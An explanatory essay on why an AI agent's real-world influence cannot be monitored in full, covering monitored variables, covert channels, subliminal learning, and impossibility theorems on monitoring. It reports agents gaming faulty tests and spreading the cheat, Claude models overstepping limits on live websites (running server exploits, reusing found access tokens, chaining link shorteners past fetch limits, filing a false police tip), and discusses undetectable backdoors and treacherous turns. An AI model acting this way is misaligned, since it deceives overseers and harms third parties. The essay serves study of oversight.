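# Why an AI system's real-world influence cannot be monitored in full, and how to choose what to monitor

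## What it means to monitor an AI system's influence

A general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot or coding assistant that runs on a large language model, can do many kinds of task in many settings, including some its developer did not plan for. People read what these systems write and act on it, and increasingly the systems also act directly. Developers connect the model to tools, which are small programs that let it send an email, edit a file, click through a website or make a payment. A model with such tools is called an AI agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, identifies this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

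Monitoring an AI system's influence means measuring what the system changes. Nobody can measure everything, so monitoring requires choosing which quantities to track. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written at the US standards agency NIST, still lists "what to monitor" as an open question.

How much agents already do is uncertain. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found no clear public information even on where people deploy them. The best trend figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute, where Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public agent tools from November 2024 to February 2026. In that time, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, though Stein could not see whether an agent ever called a downloaded tool.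 The accounting firm EY surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders, as EconoTimes reported in *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (December 2026). Of these, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Many firms are more cautious. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), 90% of retailers let agents look things up but not carry anything out.

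### From an email to a sale

Suppose the owner of a small online candle shop asks an AI agent to raise sales. The agent can use the shop's email account, a web browser, a payment card, and code that it writes and runs on the shop's website. On the first day, it writes an offer of 20% off until Sunday and emails it to 4,000 past customers. Mail servers deliver most of the emails and file the rest as spam. Some customers read the offer, a few hundred place an order, and the week's sales go up. But some of those customers would have bought at full price a fortnight later, so the next month is slower. Others mark the email as spam, and after enough of these reports, mail providers start sending the shop's order confirmations to spam too.

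An *influence channel* is a route by which an AI system's activity changes something outside the system. Examples are the path from the agent through the mailbox to the customer, a payment, and advice that the owner follows.

The owner can monitor any link in the chain from the agent's messages to their effects. A program can store each message before it is sent, or count the messages sent per day. The owner can also track unsubscribes and spam complaints, and later sales and refunds. Each quantity measured is a *monitored variable*, also called a "relevant parameter". These are unrelated to the parameters of a neural network, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A *threshold* is the value of a monitored variable at which a set response is due. For example, the owner may decide that the agent must stop sending messages once complaints pass three per thousand.

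The early links are easy to record completely, but the owner can't tell from a count of 4,000 messages whether customers found the offer welcome or a nuisance. Sales are much closer to what the owner cares about, but they have many other causes, such as December shopping. To credit the agent with anything, the owner needs a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the agent or without this particular action. Nobody can observe a baseline directly, so the owner has to estimate it, for example by withholding the offer from 400 random customers. If 4% of them buy anyway, compared with 7% of those who got the email, the offer's estimated effect is three percentage points.

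The diverted order confirmations are a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. A *diffuse effect* is spread so thinly over many people or places that it can't be seen in any single case. If each of the 4,000 recipients spends a minute on the email, the total is almost 67 hours, but none of them has anything worth reporting.

The links a monitor can observe depend on who runs it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls that agents made through the company's public interface to its Claude models. About 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The company's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is the first thing the shop agent did. Anthropic can report only how the calls appeared, because it sees them but not their results. It cannot tell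 whether a trade that Claude orders goes through, and it has no reliable way to join separate requests into one agent's session. The shop owner, by contrast, sees the orders and the complaints, but not whether ten thousand other shops are sending the same offer that week.

Rao and colleagues also stay near the start of the chain. They study only the AI system and the components it immediately interacts with, and leave out societal indicators and wider economic trends "for tractability". This limit is reasonable for a first survey, but it excludes the part of the chain where diffuse effects would appear.

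### Measuring and deciding

In the NIST report, monitoring means "any type of measurement". In oversight, people use that measurement to decide whether the result is acceptable, and they stop, correct or undo what the system did. People often use the two words interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how regulators and researchers use such terms, found them muddled, and proposed a finer division. They reserve "control" for what prevents failures before or during operation, such as a spending cap on the agent's card, and "oversight" for policy and for review after the fact.

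All oversight depends on the ability to detect failures. An audit of logs helps only if the auditor can work out from them what went wrong. How soon a failure must be detected depends on whether it can be reversed. Banks can often reverse a fraudulent payment, so checking the card statement daily may be enough. A daily check is not enough for emails, because they can't be called back once sent.

Good measurements do not determine what to do in response. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that in August 2026 an agent that ran on Claude and managed the staff of a San Francisco shop dismissed a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that the agent had lost track of the policy it had written until people reminded it. Deciding what to do about 17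 late shifts required that policy as well as the count.

### What a monitor can give a verdict on

Runtime verification, a branch of computer science, studies programs that watch other programs run, and it defines these monitors exactly. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) defines a property as a set of runs, where a run is the sequence of events a system produces. A run satisfies the property if it is in the set and violates it otherwise. A monitor reads the events in order and may at some point accept or reject the run. It is sound if its verdicts are never wrong, and complete if it reaches the right verdict on every run.

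A monitor checking the rule "the card never pays out more than $500 in a day" can report a violation as soon as a day's total passes $500, because nothing later can undo it. But while the agent keeps running, the monitor can never confirm that the rule will always hold, since a violation could come tomorrow. With the rule "every complaint eventually gets a reply", a monitor can't tell from any log whether the rule is met or broken, because an unanswered complaint may still get a reply and a new complaint may go unanswered. If the rule sets a 48-hour deadline for replies, a monitor can detect violations.

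*Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, brings in the observer, and defines monitorability for a system, a property and an observer together. Let $u$ be anything the observer may have seen so far. The property $\varphi$ is monitorable if every such $u$ has some continuation $v$ after which the observer knows whether $\varphi$ holds:

$$\forall u\ \exists v:\ \text{after } uv \text{ the observer knows } \varphi \text{ or knows } \neg\varphi$$

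The spending rule passes this test for someone who reads the card statement but fails it for someone who reads only the outgoing mail, even though the agent and the rule are the same. Other properties cannot be fully monitored for a more basic reason. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (2023) proves that no sound and complete monitor exists for a property of the form "the system is able to do this action", because a run in which the action does not happen is no evidence that it could not have happened.

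All of these definitions require someone to state the property $\varphi$ before anyone can ask whether a monitor would catch a violation, and nobody knows how to write a $\varphi$ that means "anything the owner would regret". Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual without naming a harm, but it still needs measurements and a rule for what counts as unusual, so it will miss any effect that changes none of those measurements. An owner who sets limits only on spending and the complaint rate learns whether those limits were exceeded, but learns nothing about the system's other effects.

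### Ten channels of the shop agent

The candle shop is invented, but agents like this exist. In April 2026 the AI safety startup Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona then arranged electricity and internet, placed job ads on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700.

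Before the candle shop's agent starts work, a careful owner might list its channels and, for each one, a variable to watch.

| Influence channel | Monitored variable that would reveal it |
| --- | --- |
| Marketing emails to customers | Messages per day; complaints per thousand messages |
| Emails to suppliers and partners | Orders and promises made in the shop's name |
| Text on the product pages | Returns that customers mark "not as described" |
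| Prices | Each item's price against last month's |
| Advertising | Daily spending on each advertising platform |
| Other card payments | Payee and amount of every payment |
| Code on the shop's website | Changes that go live; failed checkouts |
| Accounts and posts on other websites | New accounts and posts under the shop's name |
| Advice to the owner | Decisions the owner takes on the agent's recommendation |
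| Contact with other AI systems, such as customers' shopping assistants | Share of enquiries and orders that come from software |

The list is decent, and its row on card payments would catch a bulk order of rubber gloves. But suppose the agent finds that the line "only three left" increases orders, and puts it on every page where it is true. Visitors buy a little sooner and spend a little more than they otherwise would, perhaps two dollars each. Nobody returns a candle or complains, and the owner sees the rise in sales they asked for. This is a diffuse effect, and it raises the number the owner uses to judge success.

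The other gap is in a channel that looks too harmless to list. To set its prices, the agent opens a rival candle maker's pages every ten minutes. The rival sees hundreds of extra visits to its beeswax range, mistakes them for demand, and orders wax it cannot sell. Stein's classification counts a tool that reads web pages as perception, not action. That is usually fair, but a visit does leave a trace on the site. Nothing on the owner's list would change, because the effect is on the rival's stock. The owner could add a row for visits to other people's websites, but would first have to think of it.

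### Thermostats and chess programs

An engineer can write a complete list of a thermostat's outputs and their effects. The device reads one temperature and turns the heating on or off, which changes the room's temperature, adds to the fuel bill and wears the boiler. A chess program has more outputs, but the rules still limit them to the legal moves in each position, such as White's twenty possible first moves. Chess programs have also changed how people study openings and given cheats a tool, so narrowness is a matter of degree. But all these effects come from how the programs choose and rate moves, and the programs cannot create another channel of influence.

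In narrow domains, Manheim and Homewood explain, engineers define a system's limits in advance and enforce them in software, which requires a formal description of every relevant situation. This is how they control a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for any person to watch. Medical infusion pumps have limits on dose and flow rate, and automatic flight guidance has limits on altitude, speed and weather conditions. People still watch the pumps and the aircraft, and miscommunication and alert fatigue still cause failures.

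The shop agent can output any text, code or click, and its browser can reach the whole web. Stein distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, such as one that only transfers a cryptocurrency, from general-purpose tools, such as one that moves the mouse on a computer, and attributes the growth in action tools to the general-purpose ones. An agent's affordances, the means of acting available to it, are worth monitoring in their own right. An owner could make the agent somewhat more like the thermostat by restricting it to a tool that only changes prices, and by no more than 10%. This would not limit how customers and rivals responded to the new prices. Manheim and Homewood conclude that engineers cannot design such limits on an agent's actions where the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action, at least until someone builds reliable models of the world in which to prove that the limits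 hold.

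## Why the channels of influence cannot be listed in advance

The candle shop's owner missed the visits to the rival's website because opening a page does not look like an action. Computer security researchers found a similar gap fifty years ago, in systems much simpler than the web. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing on the data it works with. The hardest routes to block were ones that nobody had designed to carry data.

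### The confinement problem

A firm that runs someone else's tax program on its own accounts can use ordinary file permissions to keep the program away from everything else. But the program needs the accounts, and it could pass them to the program's owner. If it calculates the tax wrongly, the figures are evidence of the error, but Lampson pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to stop an arbitrary program from transmitting information to anyone except the customer who called it, which in this case is the firm.

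Some of Lampson's leaks are obvious, such as saving a copy of the customer's data where the program's owner can collect it, or sending the owner a message. The bill is a less obvious leak. The owner has to see it, and the amount can encode a few bits of the data. The program's effect on the speed of the machine is the least obvious. When the program works hard, everything else slows down a little, and another program can detect this. Lampson called routes like this last one *covert channels*, meaning those "not intended for information transfer at all". They are noisy, but as long as the effect isn't zero, a suitable code gets a message through, though it may take a very long time.

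Computer scientists now use the term "covert channel" more broadly. The lecture slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) describe covert channels as shared resources used as communication paths. A storage channel uses an attribute of the resource, such as disk space, while a timing channel uses the timing or order of programs' access to it.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, which bars a confined program from calling any other program, including the operating system. Since that is impractical, Lampson offered two other rules. First, if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. Second, the customer must determine everything that goes into the bill and the covert channels, for instance by working out the bill in advance and having the operating system hold the program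 to an agreed pace.

To apply these rules, the designers of the operating system must list every channel and block each one. Lampson thought this was possible because the number of channels is large but finite, but he conceded that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system. The examples in his note cover only the channels he had been able to think of.

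A channel can be hard to close even after designers find it. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that designers can close the storage channels and the billing channel with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels seems to slow the machine unreasonably. Removing timing channels would require giving each program a clock that depends only on its own activity. Even that might fail, because the people at the keyboard can sense time independently of the system. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

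### Searching for channels with a matrix

About a decade after Lampson's note, Richard Kemmerer of the University of California, Santa Barbara, made the search systematic. In his *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, the analyst draws up a table of everything that programs on a machine share. Each row is an attribute, such as whether a file exists or how large it is, and each column is an operation, such as reading, writing, creating or destroying a file. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation gives information about the attribute and M if it modifies the attribute, according to UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*.

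A row that contains both letters is a candidate channel. For example, writing to a file changes its size, and another operation can reveal that size. If one program can write to the file and another that should receive no information from it can learn the file's size, the analyst has found a route to examine. The analyst also has to follow chains, in which one program changes an attribute, a second reacts by changing another attribute, and a third reads the result.

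The method improves on thinking of examples. Kemmerer applied it to three descriptions of one system, in English, in a formal specification and in program code, so designers can use it before the system exists. Kemmerer's stated aim was to "increase confidence" that the analyst has found every channel, a suitably modest aim given the method's limits. According to UT Austin, the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Even a full matrix covers only the attributes and operations that someone put in it. For example, a matrix built from a description of the file system has no row for the processor's temperature, which every program changes.

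The same limit appears in the candle shop. When the agent opens a page on the other shop's website, it modifies the visitor count, which the rival reads before ordering wax. An analyst who drew up a matrix for the agent would probably miss this and mark "open a web page" with an R in every row, because opening a page is reading. A row for other people's visitor counts would reveal the channel, but nothing in the method would prompt the analyst to add one. Someone who analyses an operating system can at least get the rows from its source code, but there is no equivalent source for how a rival plans its stock or how many emails a customer will put up with.

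### What a general-purpose system adds

Lampson's problem concerned one kind of effect, the escape of information, on one machine. The owner of the candle shop wants the agent to have effects, and so can't use any of Lampson's rules. The agent can't sell candles if it is isolated. The owner can't confine the customers who read its emails, and could determine everything it sends only by writing every email in advance, which would make the agent unnecessary.

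People spread an agent's influence beyond those who receive its messages. If an agent advises a shop owner to drop a beeswax range and the owner agrees, a beekeeper two counties away loses an order without any contact with the agent. The owner may also repeat the advice to other shopkeepers, perhaps without the reasons. Each person in such a chain interprets what they hear and decides what to do, so the end result follows no fixed rule.

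Other AI systems can pass on influence in the same way, and faster. A customer's shopping assistant reads the product page and summarises it. A second agent, which does the shop's bookkeeping, reads the notes that the first agent left in a shared folder. The page and the notes can change what these systems do afterwards even if they contain no instructions.

An agent can also use its tools to get more tools. With a browser and an email address, it can open an account with a delivery company, a survey site or another AI service. With a payment card, it can hire a freelancer who has a telephone and a car. A list of the tools the owner granted on the first day is therefore incomplete, which is why some proposals call for tracking the capabilities an agent can reach rather than the permissions it starts with.

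Then there are combinations. Reading a rival's prices is harmless, and so is changing one's own. But if the rival also has an agent that does both, the two programs may settle into holding up the price of candles in both shops, although neither owner asked for this and no message passes between them. Suppose that an agent has 20 separate means of affecting the world. Counting the pairs and then all the subsets gives

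$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190, \qquad 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

If an agent has 20 means of influence, a reviewer who spent one minute on each subset of them, working day and night, would need about two years to check them all. With 30 means, it would take about 2,000 years. These figures exclude the order in which the agent uses its means and what everyone else is doing at the time.

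The figure is a poor guide to danger, since most combinations surely do nothing that their parts don't do alone. A reviewer can also rule out many combinations at once, for example by taking away the payment card, which halves the number. Still, the figure is a good reason to distrust any claim to have checked every combination. The figure is also based on a fixed set of 20 means, but the agent may acquire another within a day.

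### Traits passed on in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a channel of influence between AI models, which they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment and looked for its cause. In the experiment, researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

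Nief and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 number sequences and asked each student model 50 questions, 100 times each. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 97.9% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. The 97.9% result came when the standing instructions at the top of the conversation identified the student as ChatGPT in both training and testing. When the researchers removed those instructions for the test, the same student mentioned wolves in 13.0% of its answers. When the instructions identified it as Qwen, its real name, the figure was 0.9%.

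The effect also depended on the training method. The students learned through LoRA, a technique that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to it. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate add-on size, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It never appeared for dolphins, or in a Llama model from Meta. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. Their conclusion covers models whose weights anyone can download. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

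Two other explanations may be compatible with this one. Zur and colleagues suggest that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so training that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to the places in the sequences where teacher and student would have predicted different numbers. When they excluded those places from training, the transfer disappeared.

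This channel therefore looks less dangerous in practice than it did in 2025, but it is still strong evidence that such channels cannot all be listed in advance. The researchers filtered the content strictly, and every sequence that passed the filter was just numbers. Until Cloud and colleagues ran the experiment, an overseer would have had little reason to list random numbers as a way for one model to change another's preferences. The instability also makes such a channel harder to find, because someone who tested the wolf student under the wrong instructions would have reported no effect. Once researchers knew of the channel, though, they soon found a way to close it.

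### Cheating that spread between agents

A far larger study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), followed in November 2026. It comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code to fit the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Among agents that worked alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass.

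Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that next saw the code also cheated.

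In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents that worked alone but read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that did not read it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence accurately described the grading, and hardly anyone listing channels of bad influence would have included it.

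To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These two groups formed as the cheating spread, so they may have differed in other ways. The smaller experiments give firmer evidence of cause, because the agents' tasks were alike and only the record varied. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the share of cheats to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

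The results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. An episode at Google DeepMind suggests that the first cheat can also arise without being planted. Constantin (2026) reported in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that researchers there gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick of exploiting it spread in 27 minutes, though a quarter of the agents reported it.

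Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in Vaid's study, instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a similar result from a developer's informal test. In 200 runs in a project with a planted, approved cheat, Anthropic's coding agent never copied or removed the cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so these results are weak evidence of a stable difference between companies.

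For an overseer, the important comparison is between 7% and 94%. Anyone who tested these agents one at a time would have concluded that they rarely cheat, which is true when they work alone. The shared record was meant to let agents build on each other's work, but it also showed them what they could get away with.

### Actions on real websites

Researchers found both of those channels in experiments designed to look for them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes channels that Claude models found on the live web while staff were testing or using them for other purposes. It sorts the cases into four groups: the models exploited a basic flaw in a server's software to run commands on it, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services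 to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The link shorteners are a small example of combining tools. A tool that fetches pages under certain limits is safe enough, and so is a service that shortens web addresses, but using them together bypassed the limits. The access tokens show how one tool can lead to others. In one case, a model read the settings file of a local government's property map, found working tokens in it, and used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map.

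Anthropic had asked one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form. It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, but the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model had been told never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These rules were a blocklist, which permits anything it does not name, and they did not name forms.

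Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny relays. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So the tip did no harm to the investigation, but this was not due to the model or its instructions. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

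### Is it enough to watch the outputs?

A sceptic may think that nobody needs a list of channels, because an AI system can affect the world only through its outputs, such as messages, files and tool calls. These outputs pass through a computer that the developer or the owner controls, so a program could record all of them.

People can indeed record the outputs, and the records are valuable. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of past runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August. Those transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, which nobody at Anthropic could have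 identified seven months later without the records.

But a record is useful only to someone who knows where to look and what to look for. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, first with an automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then by having Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It worked because the company knew by then what signs to look for. During the tests, nobody was watching for internet access because the evaluators believed the models had none. They had told the models so, but a configuration mistake had given the models access.

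Some outputs, such as a payment over the limit or an intrusion into a stranger's server, are unacceptable whoever is at the other end, and a program can block them before they happen. Anthropic has built tools that, according to Bot Mutiny, stopped all of the October cases in the company's tests. That is encouraging for channels that are already known.

With most outputs, the effect depends on who receives them. Let $o$ be an output, $s$ the state of whoever or whatever receives it, and $e$ the effect, so that

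$$e = f(o, s).$$

A monitor that reads only $o$ can determine $e$ only if $f$ gives the same result for every possible $s$. The same false tip would have had a quite different effect if the website had passed it to a detective. In one of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled as accepted in the record, but only 68% copied the same code when the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the decision. The shop's offer of 20% off pleases one customer but exhausts another's patience. Output that is itself a program poses a further obstacle, because no general procedure can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

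The overseer should monitor the receivers as well as the outputs, and even rough knowledge of them helps. An owner who knows which customers have complained before, for example, can guess who will complain again. But a sceptic who recommends this gives up the claim that monitoring outputs is enough. The original difficulty also returns, because the overseer now has to list the receivers, including those who get the output second-hand, and the facts about each that make a difference.

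It is also unclear what counts as an output. A log of messages leaves out the load that a program puts on its computer, which was Lampson's example, and no log records what an agent leaves unsaid. Suppose the agent reads that a supplier has recalled a batch of faulty candles but doesn't mention it, and the owner goes on selling them. A reviewer could see the omission only by comparing the log with what the agent should have written, which would require already knowing about the recall.

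## What the impossibility proofs establish

The owner of the candle shop could close each gap described so far by adding a row to the list, but some computer scientists claim that no list or monitor could ever be enough. Yampolskiy (2024) makes the broadest case for this in *On monitorability of AI*. Others have proved narrower theorems that apply to any monitor, human or machine. These theorems are sound, but they rule out less than their titles suggest.

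### Yampolskiy's definition

Let $A$ be an AI system, $I$ its possible input states and $O$ its possible outputs. Let $U \subseteq O$ be its potential advanced capabilities. Yampolskiy defines monitorability as the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which of these capabilities will appear:

$$M(A): I \to \mathcal{P}(U)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(U)$ is the set of all subsets of $U$, so the prediction for each input is a set of capabilities, which may be empty. With three potential capabilities, there are eight possible predictions. Monitorability is high if the predictions are accurate and confident for every input. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can achieve this for advanced AI.

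This thesis is about forecasting, so it is narrower than a thesis about monitoring effects. The shop's owner can count complaints without knowing what the agent will be able to do next month. A perfect forecast of the agent's capabilities would include "can open web pages" but would still leave out the rival's surplus wax. Yampolskiy sometimes writes about predicting "unsafe impacts" instead, which is closer to the owner's problem but still means knowing about the impacts before they happen. In the same paper, he calls continuous monitoring after deployment crucial.

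The definition sets no standard for "accurately", and none of Yampolskiy's arguments relies on it. Some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

| Yampolskiy's argument | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Undetectable backdoors | A proof, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Computational irreducibility | Stephen Wolfram's idea that some systems can be predicted only by running them, with no proof that AI systems are among them |
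| Emergent capabilities | Past surprises, such as skills that GPT-4 turned out to have |
| Treacherous turn; observer effect | A scenario in which a system behaves well until it is powerful, or while someone is watching |
| Speed, scale and complexity | The limits of human attention and understanding |
| Extended mind; affordances; Heisenberg's uncertainty principle | Analogies with philosophy, psychology and physics |

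Goldwasser and colleagues proved the backdoor result. Suppose the shop buys a fraud filter from a dishonest contractor, whose training method also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter a fraudulent order very slightly so that the filter approves it. In the weaker version of the result, no efficient algorithm without the key can find an input on which this filter and an honest one differ. In the stronger version, even someone who reads the filter's full code can't tell the two apart. This limits what inspection can detect, but it requires someone to plant the backdoor, and the owner can still notice later that the approved orders were never paid for.

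The argument from emergence is weaker. Yampolskiy writes that "by definition, emergent properties cannot be pre-detected", which builds the conclusion into the definition of "emergent". Ganguli and colleagues offer better evidence when they observe that developers may not know about a capability until some input happens to elicit it. Other researchers reply that smaller models already contain early forms of these capabilities. Yampolskiy answers that this does not help detect capabilities nobody tests for. That is true, but the limit comes from which tests people have thought to run, and they can run more.

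Yampolskiy adds that the thesis could rest on other impossibility results, such as the unexplainability and unpredictability of AI. But an earlier survey, *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), lists unexplainability as not proven and the unpredictability of superhuman AI as not rigorously proven. The firmest results begin with Rice's theorem, which the survey presents without such caveats.

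### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. Running a program is a poor way to find out which it will do, because one that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow. Reading the code may not help either. A program of a few lines can search all positive whole numbers for a solution to $a^n + b^n = c^n$ with $n$ greater than 2, and stop when it finds one. It halts only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem true.

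The halting problem is to find one procedure that can always determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If there were such a procedure $H$, a programmer could write a program $C$ that runs $H$ to predict whether $C$ itself will halt, then does the opposite. If $H$ predicts that $C$ will halt, $C$ loops forever. If $H$ predicts that $C$ will run forever, $C$ halts. Either way $H$ is wrong about $C$, so $H$ cannot exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem like this *undecidable*.

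In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost everything else a program might do. He proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, which is now called Rice's theorem. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, no procedure can correctly determine, for all programs, whether a program ever sends an email. The theorem doesn't apply to whether a program contains more than a thousand lines, because that is a property of its text, and anyone can check it by counting.

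### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to dangerous AI. They imagine a checker, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that decides whether a program $R$ will harm humans when run on input $D$, which may be as complex as the state of the world. A containment system would run $R$ if and only if the checker classified it as harmless. Their proof is a *reduction*, which shows that anyone with such a checker could also solve the halting problem.

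1. Assume that $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ always finishes and is always right.
2. Pick any program $T$ and input $I$. The aim is to find out whether $T$ halts on $I$.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an action known to harm humans.
4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if $T$ halts, so it harms humans exactly when $T$ halts.
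5. Ask the checker about HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether $T$ halts.
6. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, which contradicts Turing's result. So the checker cannot exist.

The harm in this proof is a single labelled operation, and the checker only has to determine whether the program ever reaches it. The same proof would work if the last line printed a harmless message instead. The theorem therefore does not depend on anything that makes the shop agent hard to monitor, such as customers' patience or the rival's stock, and it would apply even in a world with only one influence channel.

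Alfonseca and colleagues extend their containment result from all programs to one superintelligent system by assuming that such a system must be able to simulate any program on any input. They also concede that approximate methods may work in practice, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) describes the containment result as proved "only for arbitrary programs".

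Unlike a program that runs once and halts, a deployed agent senses, plans and acts in a cycle until somebody switches it off. For robots that work this way, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) prove a close relative of Rice's theorem in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. Suppose a robot that always obeys some rule is modified to perform 100 steps of an unrelated computation in each cycle as well, and to start breaking the rule if that computation ever finishes. The modified robot obeys the rule forever exactly when the computation never halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every such robot, whether it will always obey the rule.

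That proof requires unlimited memory, because the side computation may keep needing more. Real machines have limited memory, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give a second result, about what one robot does to another. Here the observer sees both robots' programs and current data, and consults a module that must judge each interaction with a yes or no and can't answer "I don't know". They argue that no feasible module can get every case right, however it works inside.

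The first robot theorem, like the halting problem, concerns a guarantee about all future behavior. A monitor can still report a violation once it happens, as with the shop's daily spending limit.

### Counting responses with Ashby's law

A different kind of limit comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable states. Suppose the shop's agent can cause 12 kinds of trouble, and the owner has three possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different kinds of trouble turn out differently. Then each final outcome can arise in at most three ways, one for each response. Twelve kinds of trouble therefore lead to at least four different outcomes, however wisely the owner chooses:

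$$V_{\text{outcomes}} \ge \frac{V_{\text{troubles}}}{V_{\text{responses}}} = \frac{12}{3} = 4$$

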